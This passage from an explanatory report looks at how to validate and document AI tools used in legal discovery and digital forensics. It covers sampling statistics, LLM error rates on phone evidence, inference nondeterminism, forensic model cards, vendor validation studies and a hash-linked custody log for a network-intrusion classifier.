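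The 3 per cent figure is less demanding than it looks. In the company example, it would allow 13,200 missed documents and a recall of 77 per cent. If the review had found only 5,000 relevant documents instead of 45,000, the same elusion rate would mean a recall of 27 per cent. A low elusion rate is easy to achieve when relevant documents are rare, so an opponent should ask for recall as well. According to the law firm Sidley, the parties in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024) argued over whether to use elusion or recall.

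It is unclear whether a court would order a party to disclose its prompts without an agreement. Berman and colleagues advise lawyers to treat prompts as work product, as they would instructions for human reviewers. They also note that Relativity aiR writes a reason for each decision and an argument against that decision, and courts may have to decide who can see these explanations. The reasons could help an opponent spot a misread document, but a label can be wrong even when the reason for it is plausible.

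Some lawyers doubt that recall and precision (the share of flagged documents that are relevant) are enough to validate a language-model review. Cameron (2026), in *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, objected when the judge in a mock hearing approved such a review on the basis of these statistics. The statistics are still valid for the set of documents from which the sample was drawn, whatever kind of model sorted it. But a sample cannot cover decisions made after it was drawn. If lawyers change the prompt or the vendor changes the model partway through the review, the lawyers need to sample again, and they will know to do so only if someone has recorded the change.

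### What criminal investigators record

US prosecutors often demand details of a company's technology-assisted review, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The Justice Department went further in a memorandum of 3 December 2026, which told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what people instructed an AI system to do and what it did (Robinson, 2026). The memorandum does not cover investigators' own records.

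The UK's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) investigates and prosecutes complex fraud. Like other British prosecutors, it must give the defence any material that could undermine its case or help the accused. A missed document can therefore matter more than in a civil case, because it might have cleared a defendant. The official code on this duty has not specified whether software can replace line-by-line reading. SCL's *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm* reports that, after an independent review by the barrister Jonathan Fisher, the government agreed to amend the code to confirm that officers may be "aided by technology". Allowing officers to use a classifier does not by itself require anyone to measure how many relevant documents it misses.

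The SFO already uses technology-assisted review and plans to invest more in it. HSF Kramer's *The SFO publishes its 2025-26 Annual Report* notes that the annual report gives few details of what this involves. The annual report is therefore no substitute for the case-by-case figures that an opponent in *Broiler Chicken* received. The SFO may keep validation samples internally, but they would help a defendant only if the defence could see them.

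The SFO re-examined 66 past conviction cases that had relied on older document software, Autonomy, because of concerns about possible disclosure failures, according to Solicitor News' *Disclosure system glitch forces fresh review of SFO conviction cases* (2026). HSF Kramer reports that the review ended in March 2026 without finding material that cast doubt on any conviction, but that the SFO was still reviewing about 20 cases because of a later problem. A random sample from each original case could have given the reviewers an early indication of where to look, provided it came from everything the investigators had collected, not only from what the software could find.

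A *Broiler Chicken* table requires a privilege decision on every relevant document in the sample, so the SFO would need better records of privilege to send one to the defence. Law360's *Watchdog Says SFO Can't Reliably Track Privileged Materials* reports that an oversight body has found the office has no reliable system for tracking confidential communications with lawyers, a "significant risk" to its cases.

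## Repeating a language model's analysis of evidence

When a language model sorts documents into relevant and irrelevant, lawyers can check its work by sampling both groups. Investigators who use a language model on a seized phone usually want prose, such as a summary of a chat or an account of one evening. Any sentence in it may be wrong, and a second run may produce different sentences. An outside examiner can try to repeat the analysis or check each sentence directly against the phone's data.

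### Asking questions of a phone

Cellebrite sells phone-extraction software to police, and its product Guardian Investigate includes a language model. The product reads UFDR files, which are structured files that hold the extracted messages, contacts and deleted records and the links between them. According to Cellebrite's *Can You Use ChatGPT or Claude to Analyze UFDR Data?*, investigators can ask questions in ordinary language and get answers that cite specific items on the phone. The product also builds timelines from calls, messages, locations and app activity, and classifies the relationships in chats.

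Cellebrite warns against giving a PDF of this material to a general chatbot. The PDF loses the links and much of the structure, so the chatbot works from an incomplete copy. That is a good reason not to use the PDF, apart from the risk of exposing evidence to an outside company. Cellebrite goes too far in arguing that general models have no mechanism for tracing an answer to its source. An examiner can give a general model numbered records and tell it to cite them, and researchers have measured how well this works. Cellebrite gives no error rate for its own product alongside these claims.

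A phone often holds more text than a model can process at once. Many tools therefore split the data into passages, search them and give the model only the best matches, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Deep Reasoning and Large Context Windows* (2025) warns that this method can miss subtle or cross-referenced clues. For example, if one message says "bring the blue bag" and another, three weeks earlier, explains what is in it, a search may find only one of them. Language can also affect what investigators see. The survey *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a pilot in which a classification system consistently gave non-English chats low priority, which delayed the examination of relevant Arabic messages.

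### Tests on evidence with known contents

In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested how well three general models keep to the evidence. They extracted 2,192 records from a public Android 13 dataset, reviewed them by hand and gave each an identifier. The researchers instructed the models in the prompt to use only these records, cite them and indicate when the evidence was insufficient. Each model generated one report, with random word selection switched off. The researchers then split the reports into single factual claims and checked each one.

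| Model | Claims | Unsupported or contradicted | Valid citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 203 | 46 (23%) | 168 of 189 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 142 | 56 (39%) | 0 of 135 |
| Qwen3 235B | 202 | 26 (13%) | 145 of 189 |

All three reports included all 27 facts that the researchers had approved for reporting. Only three of the 547 claims contradicted the evidence. The other 125 in the third column were unsupported, which means that the records did not establish them, though they could still be true. Unsupported claims are still a serious fault in a criminal case, because a reader will assume that evidence supports the statements in a forensic report.

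For a second case, the team used an LG phone and decided in advance that nothing on it justified a reportable finding. The models still produced 48 factual claims, of which 39 were unsupported or contradicted. Das and colleagues call this a stress test, not a typical investigation, but examiners sometimes find nothing relevant, as the Norwegian police files showed.

Gemini Flash-Lite and Llama 8B are small, cheap models, and stronger ones would probably make fewer unsupported claims. The checking was also less clear-cut than it appears in the table, because the reviewers, who were all among the study's authors, disagreed at first on 118 of the 612 claims from both cases, nearly one in five. Each model wrote only one report per case, so the experiment could not show whether a second run would have made the same claims.

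In *Hey GPT-OSS, looks like you got it*, Michelet, Schneider and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that a laboratory can install on its own computer, 15 times on each of four tasks. For each task, they made four runs with random sampling and one without at each of three levels of reasoning effort. Two of the 60 runs hit a length limit, leaving 58 to score.

The model was right every time it judged whether a chat was relevant to a case and every time it looked for an attack in a laptop's command history. Its average correctness score fell to 60 per cent on a timeline of a suspected data theft and 16 per cent when it had to propose an investigative method. It sometimes recommended tools for tasks they can't do. A laboratory therefore can't use a good result on chats to validate the model for timelines.

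The numbers also depend on what researchers count. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (2026), a case study, reports that its system found every relevant artifact (a trace such as a message or a browser entry) and that 95 per cent of the artifacts it identified were correct. The system could score that well and still write an unsupported sentence about what an artifact means.

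### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token that could come next, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. Suppose a model is summarising a chat and has written "Sam". Only two next words are likely, "sold" with a score of 2 and "lent" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "sold" 73 per cent of the time and "lent" 27 per cent. At 0.7, the figures are 81 and 19 per cent. One run can therefore report a sale and another a loan from the same messages. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score. Fixing the random seed also makes the choices repeat,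 provided the scores are the same.

The scores can differ slightly between runs, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions affects the rounding. In the usual 64-bit format,

$$(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001,$$

$$0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.$$

A language model performs a very large number of additions for each token, usually on numbers stored with few digits. If "sold" and "lent" are almost equally likely to come next, a tiny change in the results can reverse their order and make even a run at temperature 0 produce different text.

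Many engineers blamed the change in order on the parallel parts of the processor, which may finish in a different order each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, found another cause. When the company repeated the same multiplication on the same data, it got exactly the same result every time, but the result changed when the same data was processed as part of a larger batch.

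Servers process requests from several users together, and the software divides up the calculations differently depending on the number of requests. A laboratory's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is, even though other users' text is kept separate. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that changing the number or type of graphics processors can also alter a model's answers at temperature 0.

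A tool that uses retrieval has another source of variation. By the time an investigator repeats a question a year later, the laboratory may have recovered more deleted messages or rebuilt the search index. If the search then selects different passages, even a model that always gives the same output for the same input may give a different answer.

The provider of a hosted model can change its weights, the hidden instructions added to each prompt or the numerical format without changing the product name or notifying users. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) reran published experiments on commercial models, 30 times in several cases. For one experiment, 21 of the original values fell outside the 95 per cent interval calculated from the new runs, although the general trends held. A model update or an unusual result in the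 original experiment could explain the difference.

The same published weights can run on different systems. Das and colleagues used one hosting company to run Qwen on the LG phone's data and another to run it on the public dataset. They recorded both companies' names but did not test whether changing the host affected the output. Whoever operates the model has to supply the proof of which version ran.

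An investigator's notes may also paraphrase the question, and rewording a question can change the model's answer. In *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), researchers asked the model DeepSeek whether to shut down a computer immediately during a suspected ransomware attack, and equivalent wordings of the question got conflicting answers. An examiner therefore has to keep the exact wording.

### Forcing identical output

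Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect of batching by sending Qwen3 235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers shared the same first 102 tokens. Feynman's birthplace then appeared as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in eight.

Queens and New York City are both correct answers, because Queens is part of New York City. A word-for-word comparison would therefore exaggerate how much the answers disagreed about his birthplace. Since no answer made up more than 7.8 per cent of the total, the chance that two random runs would match exactly was at most 7.8 per cent. An outside examiner who gets different wording should compare the factual claims before concluding that the original finding was not reproduced.

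The company then rewrote the calculations so that the software added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. To measure the slowdown, the company sent 1,000 shorter requests to a smaller model on one graphics processor. The standard software took 26 seconds and the first deterministic version took 55. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60 per cent longer than the standard software. A laboratory that analyses a phone overnight could easily accept that delay.

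The slowdown is harder to accept on a shared server. vLLM and SGLang, two programs that many organisations use to run language models, have adopted the method. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested it in *LLM-42* with eleven simultaneous requests. The server produced 931 tokens a second when none of the requests required deterministic output, but only 415 when one did, because all eleven then had to use the slower calculations.

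Gond and colleagues propose generating text at full speed and checking it afterwards. The software recalculates a short stretch of text in a batch of fixed size, keeps the tokens that match and regenerates everything from the first mismatch. More than half of the requests needed no regeneration, and users who don't need identical output avoid the extra computation. *CoRun* (2026) uses a simpler method, which is to pad the batches.

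A small difference between two outputs can spread because each new token depends on the text before it. Once a summary says "lent", for example, it will probably go on to describe a loan. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after one token differed, almost nothing that followed matched.

None of these methods guarantees that a rerun will match the original on every computer. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different graphics processor or software version may still change the numbers. To repeat the analysis, a defence expert would need the laboratory's hardware and software configuration as well as the model's weights.

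### What 60 matching runs establish

Suppose a model concludes that a chat arranges a drug sale, and an examiner repeats the analysis 60 times with random sampling. Every run agrees with the original. Let $d$ be the chance that a new run would disagree. If the runs are independent, the chance of 60 agreements in a row is $(1-d)^{60}$. The upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval is the value of $d$ at which that chance is 5 per cent:

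$$(1-d)^{60} = 0.05, \qquad d = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049.$$

The examiner can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the disagreement rate is below about 5 per cent. Fewer runs show much less:

| Matching runs | Upper limit on the disagreement rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Michelet and colleagues made 60 runs, but only four with random sampling for each combination of task and reasoning level. Those four could all agree even if the model gave a different answer half the time. A rare answer can easily fail to appear even in 60 runs. If a variant appears in eight of 1,000 runs, as "New York City" did, there is a 62 per cent chance that it won't appear in 60.

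The calculation also fails if the runs aren't independent. On a deterministic system, all 60 reruns give the same output, so they count as only one run. If the provider has updated the model since the original analysis, the reruns measure the stability of the new version. A laboratory could watch for updates by sending the same 60 test prompts every week, but an update that changes 2 per cent of answers would leave all 60 answers unchanged about 30 per cent of the time.

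Repeated sampling can still reveal a near-tie that one deterministic run would hide. At temperature 0, the model in the earlier example writes "sold" every time, even though "lent" was nearly as likely. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues more generally against deterministic inference on these grounds and recommends studying the spread of answers. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, also recommend this. They gave language models the same data-analysis task 480 times, with ten runs for each combination of model, prompting strategy and temperature, and the results varied considerably even under identical settings.

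Agreement between runs does not guarantee accuracy. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) ran models ten times on sets of 100 items. On one task, Llama 3.3 70B gave the same answers in all ten runs under two of the prompting strategies, but was right only 31 per cent of the time with one and 28 per cent with the other. Taking the majority answer of ten runs raised accuracy by an average of less than 0.3 percentage points across all models and strategies.

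A majority vote can cancel mistakes that vary at random from run to run, but not those that come from the weights, the prompt or the evidence supplied, because every run shares them. For example, the prompt for the timeline task in Michelet and colleagues' experiment described a suspected data theft and required a yes or no, but the records did not settle whether anyone had copied the file to a USB drive. The model's answer matched the suspicion in every run. The evaluators found its justification satisfactory in only three of the 14 runs they could score.

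The prompt was part of the problem because it did not allow the answer "the evidence does not show this". An investigator could easily write such a prompt by accident. It would be useful to run the same timeline again with a neutral description of the case, or with the opposite suspicion. If the answer changes with the suspicion, it is poor evidence of what happened on the computer, even if the laboratory gets identical answers each time it reruns the original prompt.

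### A fixed model or a checked lead

Afroze, in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, proposes that anyone who offers generated text in court should have to record the model version, the complete prompt, the sampling settings and the exact output. Under this proposal, if nobody can reproduce the output, investigators could use it for leads, but a court should not admit it as substantive evidence without independent corroboration.

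A laboratory can best meet this standard by running a fixed model on its own computers. The laboratory then controls the updates, the evidence stays in the building, and a defence expert can rerun the original prompt and then vary it. An identical rerun would also show that nobody had edited the saved output. But a model that is consistently wrong would still satisfy a repeatability rule.

An examiner can instead treat everything in the model's output as a lead and verify it in the source data. If the output includes a claim that Sam offered to sell a pistol on 3 May, the examiner opens the message in the forensic copy, reads the conversation around it and checks the sender and the time. The message then becomes the evidence, so it no longer matters much whether the model would find it again. The examiner can do this even after the provider has withdrawn the model.

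Each of the six reports in Das and colleagues' experiment contained about 100 claims, so verifying one report at three minutes a claim would take about five hours. An examiner in a hurry may check that the cited message exists but not that it supports the sentence citing it. Output can still steer an investigation when it is called a lead, as the New Jersey court recognised when it ordered disclosure of the face search in Arteaga's case.

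The biggest weakness is that an examiner can check every sentence in a summary and never learn about a message that the model left out. The examiner also can't verify a statement such as "the chats contain no discussion of weapons" by opening a single source record. To check such a statement, the examiner needs to search by other means and read a random sample of the messages that the model did not select, much as lawyers sample discarded documents.

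Every claim in a report should at least be verified, because verification, unlike repeating the analysis, tests whether the claim is true. Repeatability matters more when the model's own judgement is the finding, for instance when it has ranked thousands of chats by relevance and people have read only the top few hundred. The outside examiner then has to study how the model behaves, which is far easier if the model stays unchanged.

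The two approaches use many of the same records, but for different purposes:

| Record | For an identical rerun | For checking claims against the source |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, including hidden instructions | Supplies the same input | Shows whether the question suggested the answer |
| Retrieved passages, in order | Supplies the same evidence | Shows which messages the model never received |
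| Temperature, other settings and seed | Reproduces the choice of tokens | Rarely needed |
| Model version, weights, software and hardware | Reproduces the calculation | Helps to identify known faults |
| Raw output | Gives the text to compare | Gives the claims to check |
| Examiner's checks | Not needed | Show what a person confirmed, corrected or rejected |

The examiner should document the location of each supporting record in the forensic copy and the name of the person who compared it with the claim. The examiner should also note any disagreement between reviewers, because the defence can use it to decide which claims to look at first.

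The raw output should include any reasoning text the model wrote before its answer. In the timeline runs, Michelet and colleagues found doubts in that text that were missing from the final yes or no. They caution that the reasoning text does not reliably explain how the model reached its answer. Even so, a defence lawyer would want to know that a confident "yes" in the report came after a passage about how little the records could confirm.

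## Model cards for forensic software

A processing record describes one use of a model in one case. An outside examiner also needs facts that stay the same from case to case, such as which pictures the developer used for training and how often the model errs. The developer can set these out in a model card, a structured document that describes the model's purpose, training and test data, and known limits.

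Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to report error rates separately for different groups of people and different conditions, because a good average can hide poor performance on one group. Timnit Gebru, one of the nine, had led a 2018 proposal for "datasheets for datasets", modelled on the datasheets that electronics manufacturers supply with each component. Each dataset's datasheet would explain who collected the data and why, what it contains, how people labelled it and which uses to avoid.

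### The Digital Forensics Model Card

Di Maio (2025), in *Forensics Model Cards Generator, V1*, adapted the idea to digital forensics and supplied a web form for producing the cards. Each card has six sections:

| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| Identification and context | Card number, card version, owner, whether the model runs alone or inside a larger tool |
| Case context | Scope of the investigation and the hypotheses under test |
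| Classification and approach | Branch of digital forensics and type of reasoning |
| Quality and limitations | Biases, errors and their causes |
| Top-level elements | Algorithm, tools, evaluation approach, degree of confidence and similar entries |
| Data types and processes | Sixteen processing steps, from reading raw data to flagging content with AI |

Several fields use controlled vocabularies, which are fixed lists of terms. For the type of reasoning, a developer can choose deductive, inductive, abductive, retroductive or a mixture. The form then produces the card as formatted text for people and as JSON, a text format with named fields that other software can read. A laboratory could therefore search the cards for all its tools and find, for example, every model with unrepresentative training data. But the fixed terms give little detail, so a defence expert can't learn from "data bias"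 which kinds of picture the developer left out.

The sixteen steps come from the model of forensic tools by Hargreaves and colleagues. They studied the documentation of three products, Autopsy, AXIOM and X-Ways, and worked out what each processing stage needs from earlier ones and which errors it can add. For example, before a classifier can examine a photograph, the tool has to recognise the file as a picture, and it may first have to extract it from a zip file or an office document. If those stages deliver 95 per cent of the firearm pictures and the classifier flags 90 per cent of what it receives, the tool finds only 85.5 per cent. The 90 per cent figure is accurate for the classifier, but a developer who reports it alone overstates how many firearm pictures the tool finds.

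Hargreaves and colleagues wanted tools to export the results of every stage in a standard format, so that testers could compare each stage's results with known data. A model card only describes the stages, so it is a much weaker safeguard.

The case section is an odd fit because a vendor can't know the hypotheses in a future investigation, so a laboratory would have to complete a new card for every case. The card also has no separate field for training data or measured error rates, which were central to the original idea of model cards.

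The software for the 2025 form also validates only the format of the card's number, such as DF-MC-2026-001. Every other field can be left blank, and Di Maio acknowledges that this may lead to incomplete cards. The version number belongs to the card, so a developer should raise it after correcting a spelling mistake but need not do so after replacing the model's weights. Typing in version details by hand is also error-prone. The paper itself, for example, has December 2025 on its first page and December 2024 on its last.

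### The W3C group's revision

Di Maio chairs the AI Knowledge Representation Community Group at W3C, an organisation that develops web standards. Anyone can join the group, and its reports are not official W3C standards. In a 2026 draft, the group reduced the six sections to three: facts about the model, the processing steps it takes part in, and free text. It dropped the case section and made the model's own version a required field. It also added optional fields for training data, test data and performance figures, which developers "should" fill in when they have the information.

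The required fields are easy to satisfy. These five lines could all appear in a valid card:

```
"version": "latest"
"bias_type": "none-identified"
"error_type": "multiple"
"training_data": ""
"performance_metrics": ""
```

A developer who searched thoroughly for bias and found none would enter the same term as one who never looked. "Multiple" is a natural choice of error type because nearly every classifier produces both false negatives and false positives, but it doesn't specify which errors the developer means.

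### A card for the firearms classifier

Suppose the developer of the classifier that sorted the seized phone's photographs fills in the W3C card properly. In shortened form, the invented card might contain these entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Firearm classifier 2.1 |
| Intended use | Selecting pictures for a person to look at |
| Out-of-scope uses | Deciding whether a gun is real; identifying its make |
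| Training data | 120,000 labelled pictures: 70% from shop and auction catalogues, 25% from photo-sharing sites, 5% phone snapshots |
| Test data | 6,000 pictures, none of them used in training; 1,000 show firearms |
| Known failures | Flags toy guns; misses guns in pictures stored upside down |

The developer reports the errors by type of image, at a threshold of 0.80:

| Image type | Firearms missed | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
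|---|---|---|
| Catalogue photographs | 16 of 800 (2%) | 20 of 4,000 (0.5%) |
| Daylight snapshots | 15 of 150 (10%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Dim indoor snapshots | 20 of 50 (40%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| All | 51 of 1,000 (5.1%) | 38 of 5,000 (0.76%) |

The bottom row looks good mainly because four-fifths of the test pictures came from catalogues. A defence expert can recalculate it for the phone in her case. If $s_k$ is the share of the phone's pictures that belong to type $k$, and $e_k$ is the error rate for that type, the expected rate on the phone is

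$$e = \sum_k s_k e_k.$$

If half the phone's pictures are daylight snapshots and half are dim indoor ones, the expected miss rate is $0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 40\% = 25\%$, and the expected rate of false flags is 3 per cent. If 200 of the 40,000 pictures show firearms, she should expect about 50 missed firearms and 1,194 false flags. Using the averages in the bottom row, she would have expected 10 and 302.

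Her estimate is rough because it assumes that firearms are equally common in both kinds of snapshot, and because the 40 per cent comes from only 50 pictures, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 26 to 55 per cent. It is still good enough to direct her work. She can ask for the dim pictures that scored just below the threshold, look for toys among the flagged ones and check whether the software turned pictures upright before classifying them. If the threshold in the processing record is 0.90, the developer's table does not apply and the classifier may have missed even more.

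### Which weights the card describes

All of this helps her only if the card describes the model that ran on the phone. The W3C draft has no field for a hash of the weights or of a dataset. A developer could put a hash in the version field, which accepts any text, but the rules don't require it. If the developer retrains the classifier and keeps the version number 2.1, the old card remains valid even though its error table describes the old weights.

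A test dataset needs its own hash because a developer could drop the hardest pictures and publish better figures under the same description. The developer can hash every picture, list the hashes with their labels, and then hash the list. Anyone who later gains access to the data can repeat the calculation and confirm that it is the same set. Even if the card includes hashes of both the model weights and the dataset, the laboratory would still need model version attestation to link those weights to a particular output.

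### Training data that nobody may share

Developers of forensic classifiers that detect images of child sexual abuse can't publish the training pictures, and a defence expert would normally commit a crime by keeping copies. The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group prohibits model cards from including personal information from cases or training samples that contain real evidence. It also suggests restricting access to detailed cards for tools in active investigations, because criminals could use a list of weaknesses to avoid detection. That concern is reasonable for a public website but a poor reason to withhold a card from a defendant's expert, whom a court can bind with a protective order.

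The easiest substitute for the data is a provenance statement, in which the developer explains who supplied the pictures, when, and under what legal authority, how many there are of each type, and who labelled them. A reader can then spot gaps in coverage, such as a shortage of dim pictures, but has to trust the developer that the labels are correct.

An expert with restricted access can check those labels. Under section 3509(m) of Title 18 of the US Code, abuse images that are evidence in a criminal case stay with the government or the court, and the defence's expert examines them at a government facility. An expert could inspect a random sample of training pictures under similar conditions, although a vendor's training set is not automatically evidence in the case.

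An independent test is better than either for measuring errors. An organisation with legal permission to hold such images can run the frozen model on its own collection and publish the error rates by image type. It must make sure the developer did not train on the same images. Suppose 40 per cent of the test images were also in the training set, and the model finds 99 per cent of those but only 80 per cent of new ones. The measured detection rate would be $0.4 \times 99\% + 0.6 \times 80\% = 87.6\%$, which overstates how well the model would perform on new images.

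The tester can check for such overlap by comparing hashes, without seeing the developer's pictures. This finds exact copies but misses resized ones. The tester should also publish a hash of the tested model's weights, or the vendor could cite the result for a later model.

### What vendors publish

Di Maio expects limited adoption of model cards without mandates or incentives, and vendors' current documentation supports this. ronin4n6labs' *New White Paper* (2026) summarises a survey of vendor documentation for audio, image, video and digital forensic tools. The documentation gave no error rates specific to forensic use and no way to trace the machine-learning steps, and it often did not disclose that a tool used machine learning. The survey relied on public documents, so vendors may give their customers more information.

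Magnet Forensics, which makes AXIOM, discloses more than that about another product, Magnet Verify. Examiners use Verify to judge whether a photograph or video came straight from a camera or whether someone edited or generated it. Magnet Forensics' *Evaluating the use of AI in digital evidence and courtroom admissibility* explains that one part of the program compares a file's structure with known examples, while a machine-learning part estimates which brand or model produced it. An automated summary then puts the findings into plain language. According to Magnet Forensics' *Making media authentication easier to understand with automated analysis*, users can trace each conclusion through a decision tree to the tests behind it. Together, the two pages cover some of a card's fields:

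| Information on a full card | Magnet's two pages |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Checking the origin and authenticity of media files |
| Role of machine learning | Disclosed |
| Model version | Not given |
| Training data | Not given |
| Error rates | No figures; the company says it publishes test results for users |
| Limits | The machine-learning part returns a result only at 90% confidence or higher |
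| Repeatability | Testing logs; the company says the same file always gives the same outcome |

The 90 per cent limit is a threshold for the model's confidence, not an error rate. A model can be highly confident and wrong, particularly about a video from a phone absent from its training data. To interpret the limit, an expert would need to know how often results above it are correct and how many files get no result. Magnet Forensics itself lists a known or potential error rate among the factors US courts consider, and warns that a confidence figure needs context.

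On 26 October 2026 Magnet Forensics (2026) launched an AI research lab to publish peer-reviewed studies, beginning with one in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* on Verify's automated conclusions. *Magnet Forensics Launches Magnet AI Research Lab To Provide Peer-Backed Evidence* (Forensic Focus, 2026) reports that the researchers assembled 14 videos of known origin, including camera originals, edited files, social media content, AI-generated videos and files chosen to be difficult. Twenty trained examiners assessed each video, and the researchers compared the examiners' opinions and Verify's conclusions with the videos' known origins.

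This is real validation, which Cybercheck's creator never produced for his percentages. Magnet Forensics summarises the result in *Evaluating the use of a novel expert system* by saying that the system performs "22% better than a human". If the examiners were right 75 per cent of the time, this could mean that the system was right 97 per cent of the time (a 22-percentage-point increase) or about 92 per cent (a 22 per cent relative increase).

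Fourteen files are also too few to establish a low error rate. Even if the system judged all 14 correctly, its error rate on similar files could be as high as 19 per cent, by the same calculation as for matching runs of a language model. The examiners' 280 assessments don't enlarge the sample, because they all covered the same 14 files. The files were of five kinds, with fewer than three of each on average, so the study is too small to give the error rate for each kind, which a good model card should include.

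Magnet's own team carried out the study. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences' 2026 conference programme lists a talk with nearly the same title by Brandon Epstein and Bertram Lyons, both from Medex Forensics, the company that created the product. The Society of American Archivists describes Lyons as Medex's founder and chief executive, and Magnet Forensics' *Meet the Experts* describes Epstein as a co-founder. Magnet Forensics bought Medex in August 2024 and later renamed the product Magnet Verify. Epstein now works for Magnet and chairs SWGDE, which produced much of the guidance on digital evidence discussed earlier.

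These connections do not make the result wrong. A tool's builders often know best which files are difficult for it, and outside reviewers read the paper before publication. But a vendor's team that chooses the test files can favour its own product without intending to, and a reviewer who sees only the manuscript can't detect that. A laboratory with no stake in Verify could run the same version on several hundred files of its own choosing and publish every result, including the files for which the system gave no answer.

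## A frozen model and a signed record of each step

A model card describes one model version, but it does not show that the laboratory ran that version on a particular phone. To show this, the laboratory has to keep the model unchanged and record each step so that nobody can later edit the record without being detected. In *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Digital Chain of Custody*, Vela and Pellicer (2026) describe MODEXRE, a system for investigating attacks on computer networks that combines a frozen model with a linked record. They are unusually open about what went wrong while they built it.

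### Separate modes for training and casework

In MODEXRE's Laboratory mode, developers train a classifier that sorts network events into categories such as normal traffic, password guessing and port scanning (probing computers for services that accept connections). They can change anything, and they keep no chain of custody because they handle no case evidence. When they are satisfied with a model, they certify it by giving it a version number and computing a hash that identifies its weights and configuration. In Formal mode, which is for casework, an investigator can apply the certified model to evidence after a hash check but cannot retrain it.

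The split also deals with a shortage of training material. Traffic from a real case is private, and one incident yields at most a few thousand events. Vela and Pellicer therefore train on public research datasets and synthetic data, which they could show to a court in full, unlike the material used to train classifiers for abuse images.

In Formal mode, evidence goes through six steps:

1. Ingestion reads in an alert, a firewall log or a packet capture (a recording of network traffic).
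2. Normalisation converts it to a common format.
3. Aggregation counts how many events the same sender produced in the previous 60 seconds, and how many computers and ports it contacted.
4. Feature extraction selects the numbers that the model needs.
5. The frozen model assigns a category.
6. The software writes the report.

The custody log stores hashes of each operation's input and output, and links each entry to the one before. If the output hash of one operation equals the input hash of the next, nobody changed the data in between. The log has no digital signatures, so it can reveal a change but not who made it. Vela and Pellicer chose this middle level of protection to keep the system simple, and they plan to add signatures.

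### High scores and a failed test on real traffic

Vela and Pellicer wrote 139 automated tests for the software, some of which simulate tampering with the custody log. They judged the models mainly by macro F1. For one category with precision $P$ and recall $R$,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and macro F1 is the plain average over all categories, however rare. Suppose 990 of 1,000 events are normal and ten come from a worm, a program that spreads by itself. A model that calls everything normal is right 99 per cent of the time, but its macro F1 is only about 0.50 because it scores zero on worms.

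High scores were misleading in three cases. An early model scored 0.984 on a public dataset, mostly by using the time of each event. The dataset combined recordings from separate sessions, one for each kind of attack, so the time indicated the kind of attack. Without the time, the score fell to 0.662. Another model used 78 features and scored 0.9992, but a typical alert from real monitoring software provides values for only four of them. With the other 74 set to zero, the model classified a real password-guessing alert as normal. A version with five features scored 0.9655 and classified the same alert as malicious.

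Vela and Pellicer found the third case when they gave the system 16 seconds of traffic from their own computer. The system labelled all 111 events as attacks, 84 as password guessing and 27 as port scans, although a manual check had found legitimate web connections. One cause was the aggregation step, which counted a busy computer's events without allowing for the length of the recording. They also found that their certification software had trained models only to separate normal from abnormal traffic, even when the training data listed the type of attack.

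Version 2 of the model, certified on 6 August 2026, had this fault and had never learned to tell a port scan from a worm, yet its macro F1 was 0.9932. Vela and Pellicer discarded it, but an investigator could have used it in a case with a valid hash and a flawless custody log. Those records would have proved that an unaltered version 2 produced the output, but not that the output was accurate. The only sign of the fault was an empty list of categories in the metadata file stored with the model. A rule against certifying a model with an empty list would have stopped version 2 from being certified.

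Version 3 distinguishes 18 categories. On the same test data, its macro F1 is 0.6214 and its accuracy is about 89 per cent. Much of the drop is due to the harder task. Vela and Pellicer argue that version 3 misses attacks more often than it misnames them, because its average precision (0.76) is higher than its average recall (0.59). That does not follow, because a model that must choose one of 18 categories can miss a worm by calling it a port scan. A table of which categories it confuses would show which error is more common.

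On the 16-second recording, version 3 classified about 87 per cent of events as normal. This is encouraging, but the result comes from a single recording, the same one that had exposed the faults. Vela and Pellicer add that version 3 correctly identified a scanning computer in it, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the traffic was legitimate. They also do not say which version produced the 111 attack labels. A model with only the labels "normal" and "abnormal" could not have output "port scan", so the training fault may not explain that failure. A custody record containing the model's hash would have identified the version used.

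Most of the tests on real evidence covered scanning, and no lawyer or court has evaluated the system. The most serious fault occurred in Laboratory mode, where MODEXRE keeps no custody log.

### Six linked records for one photograph

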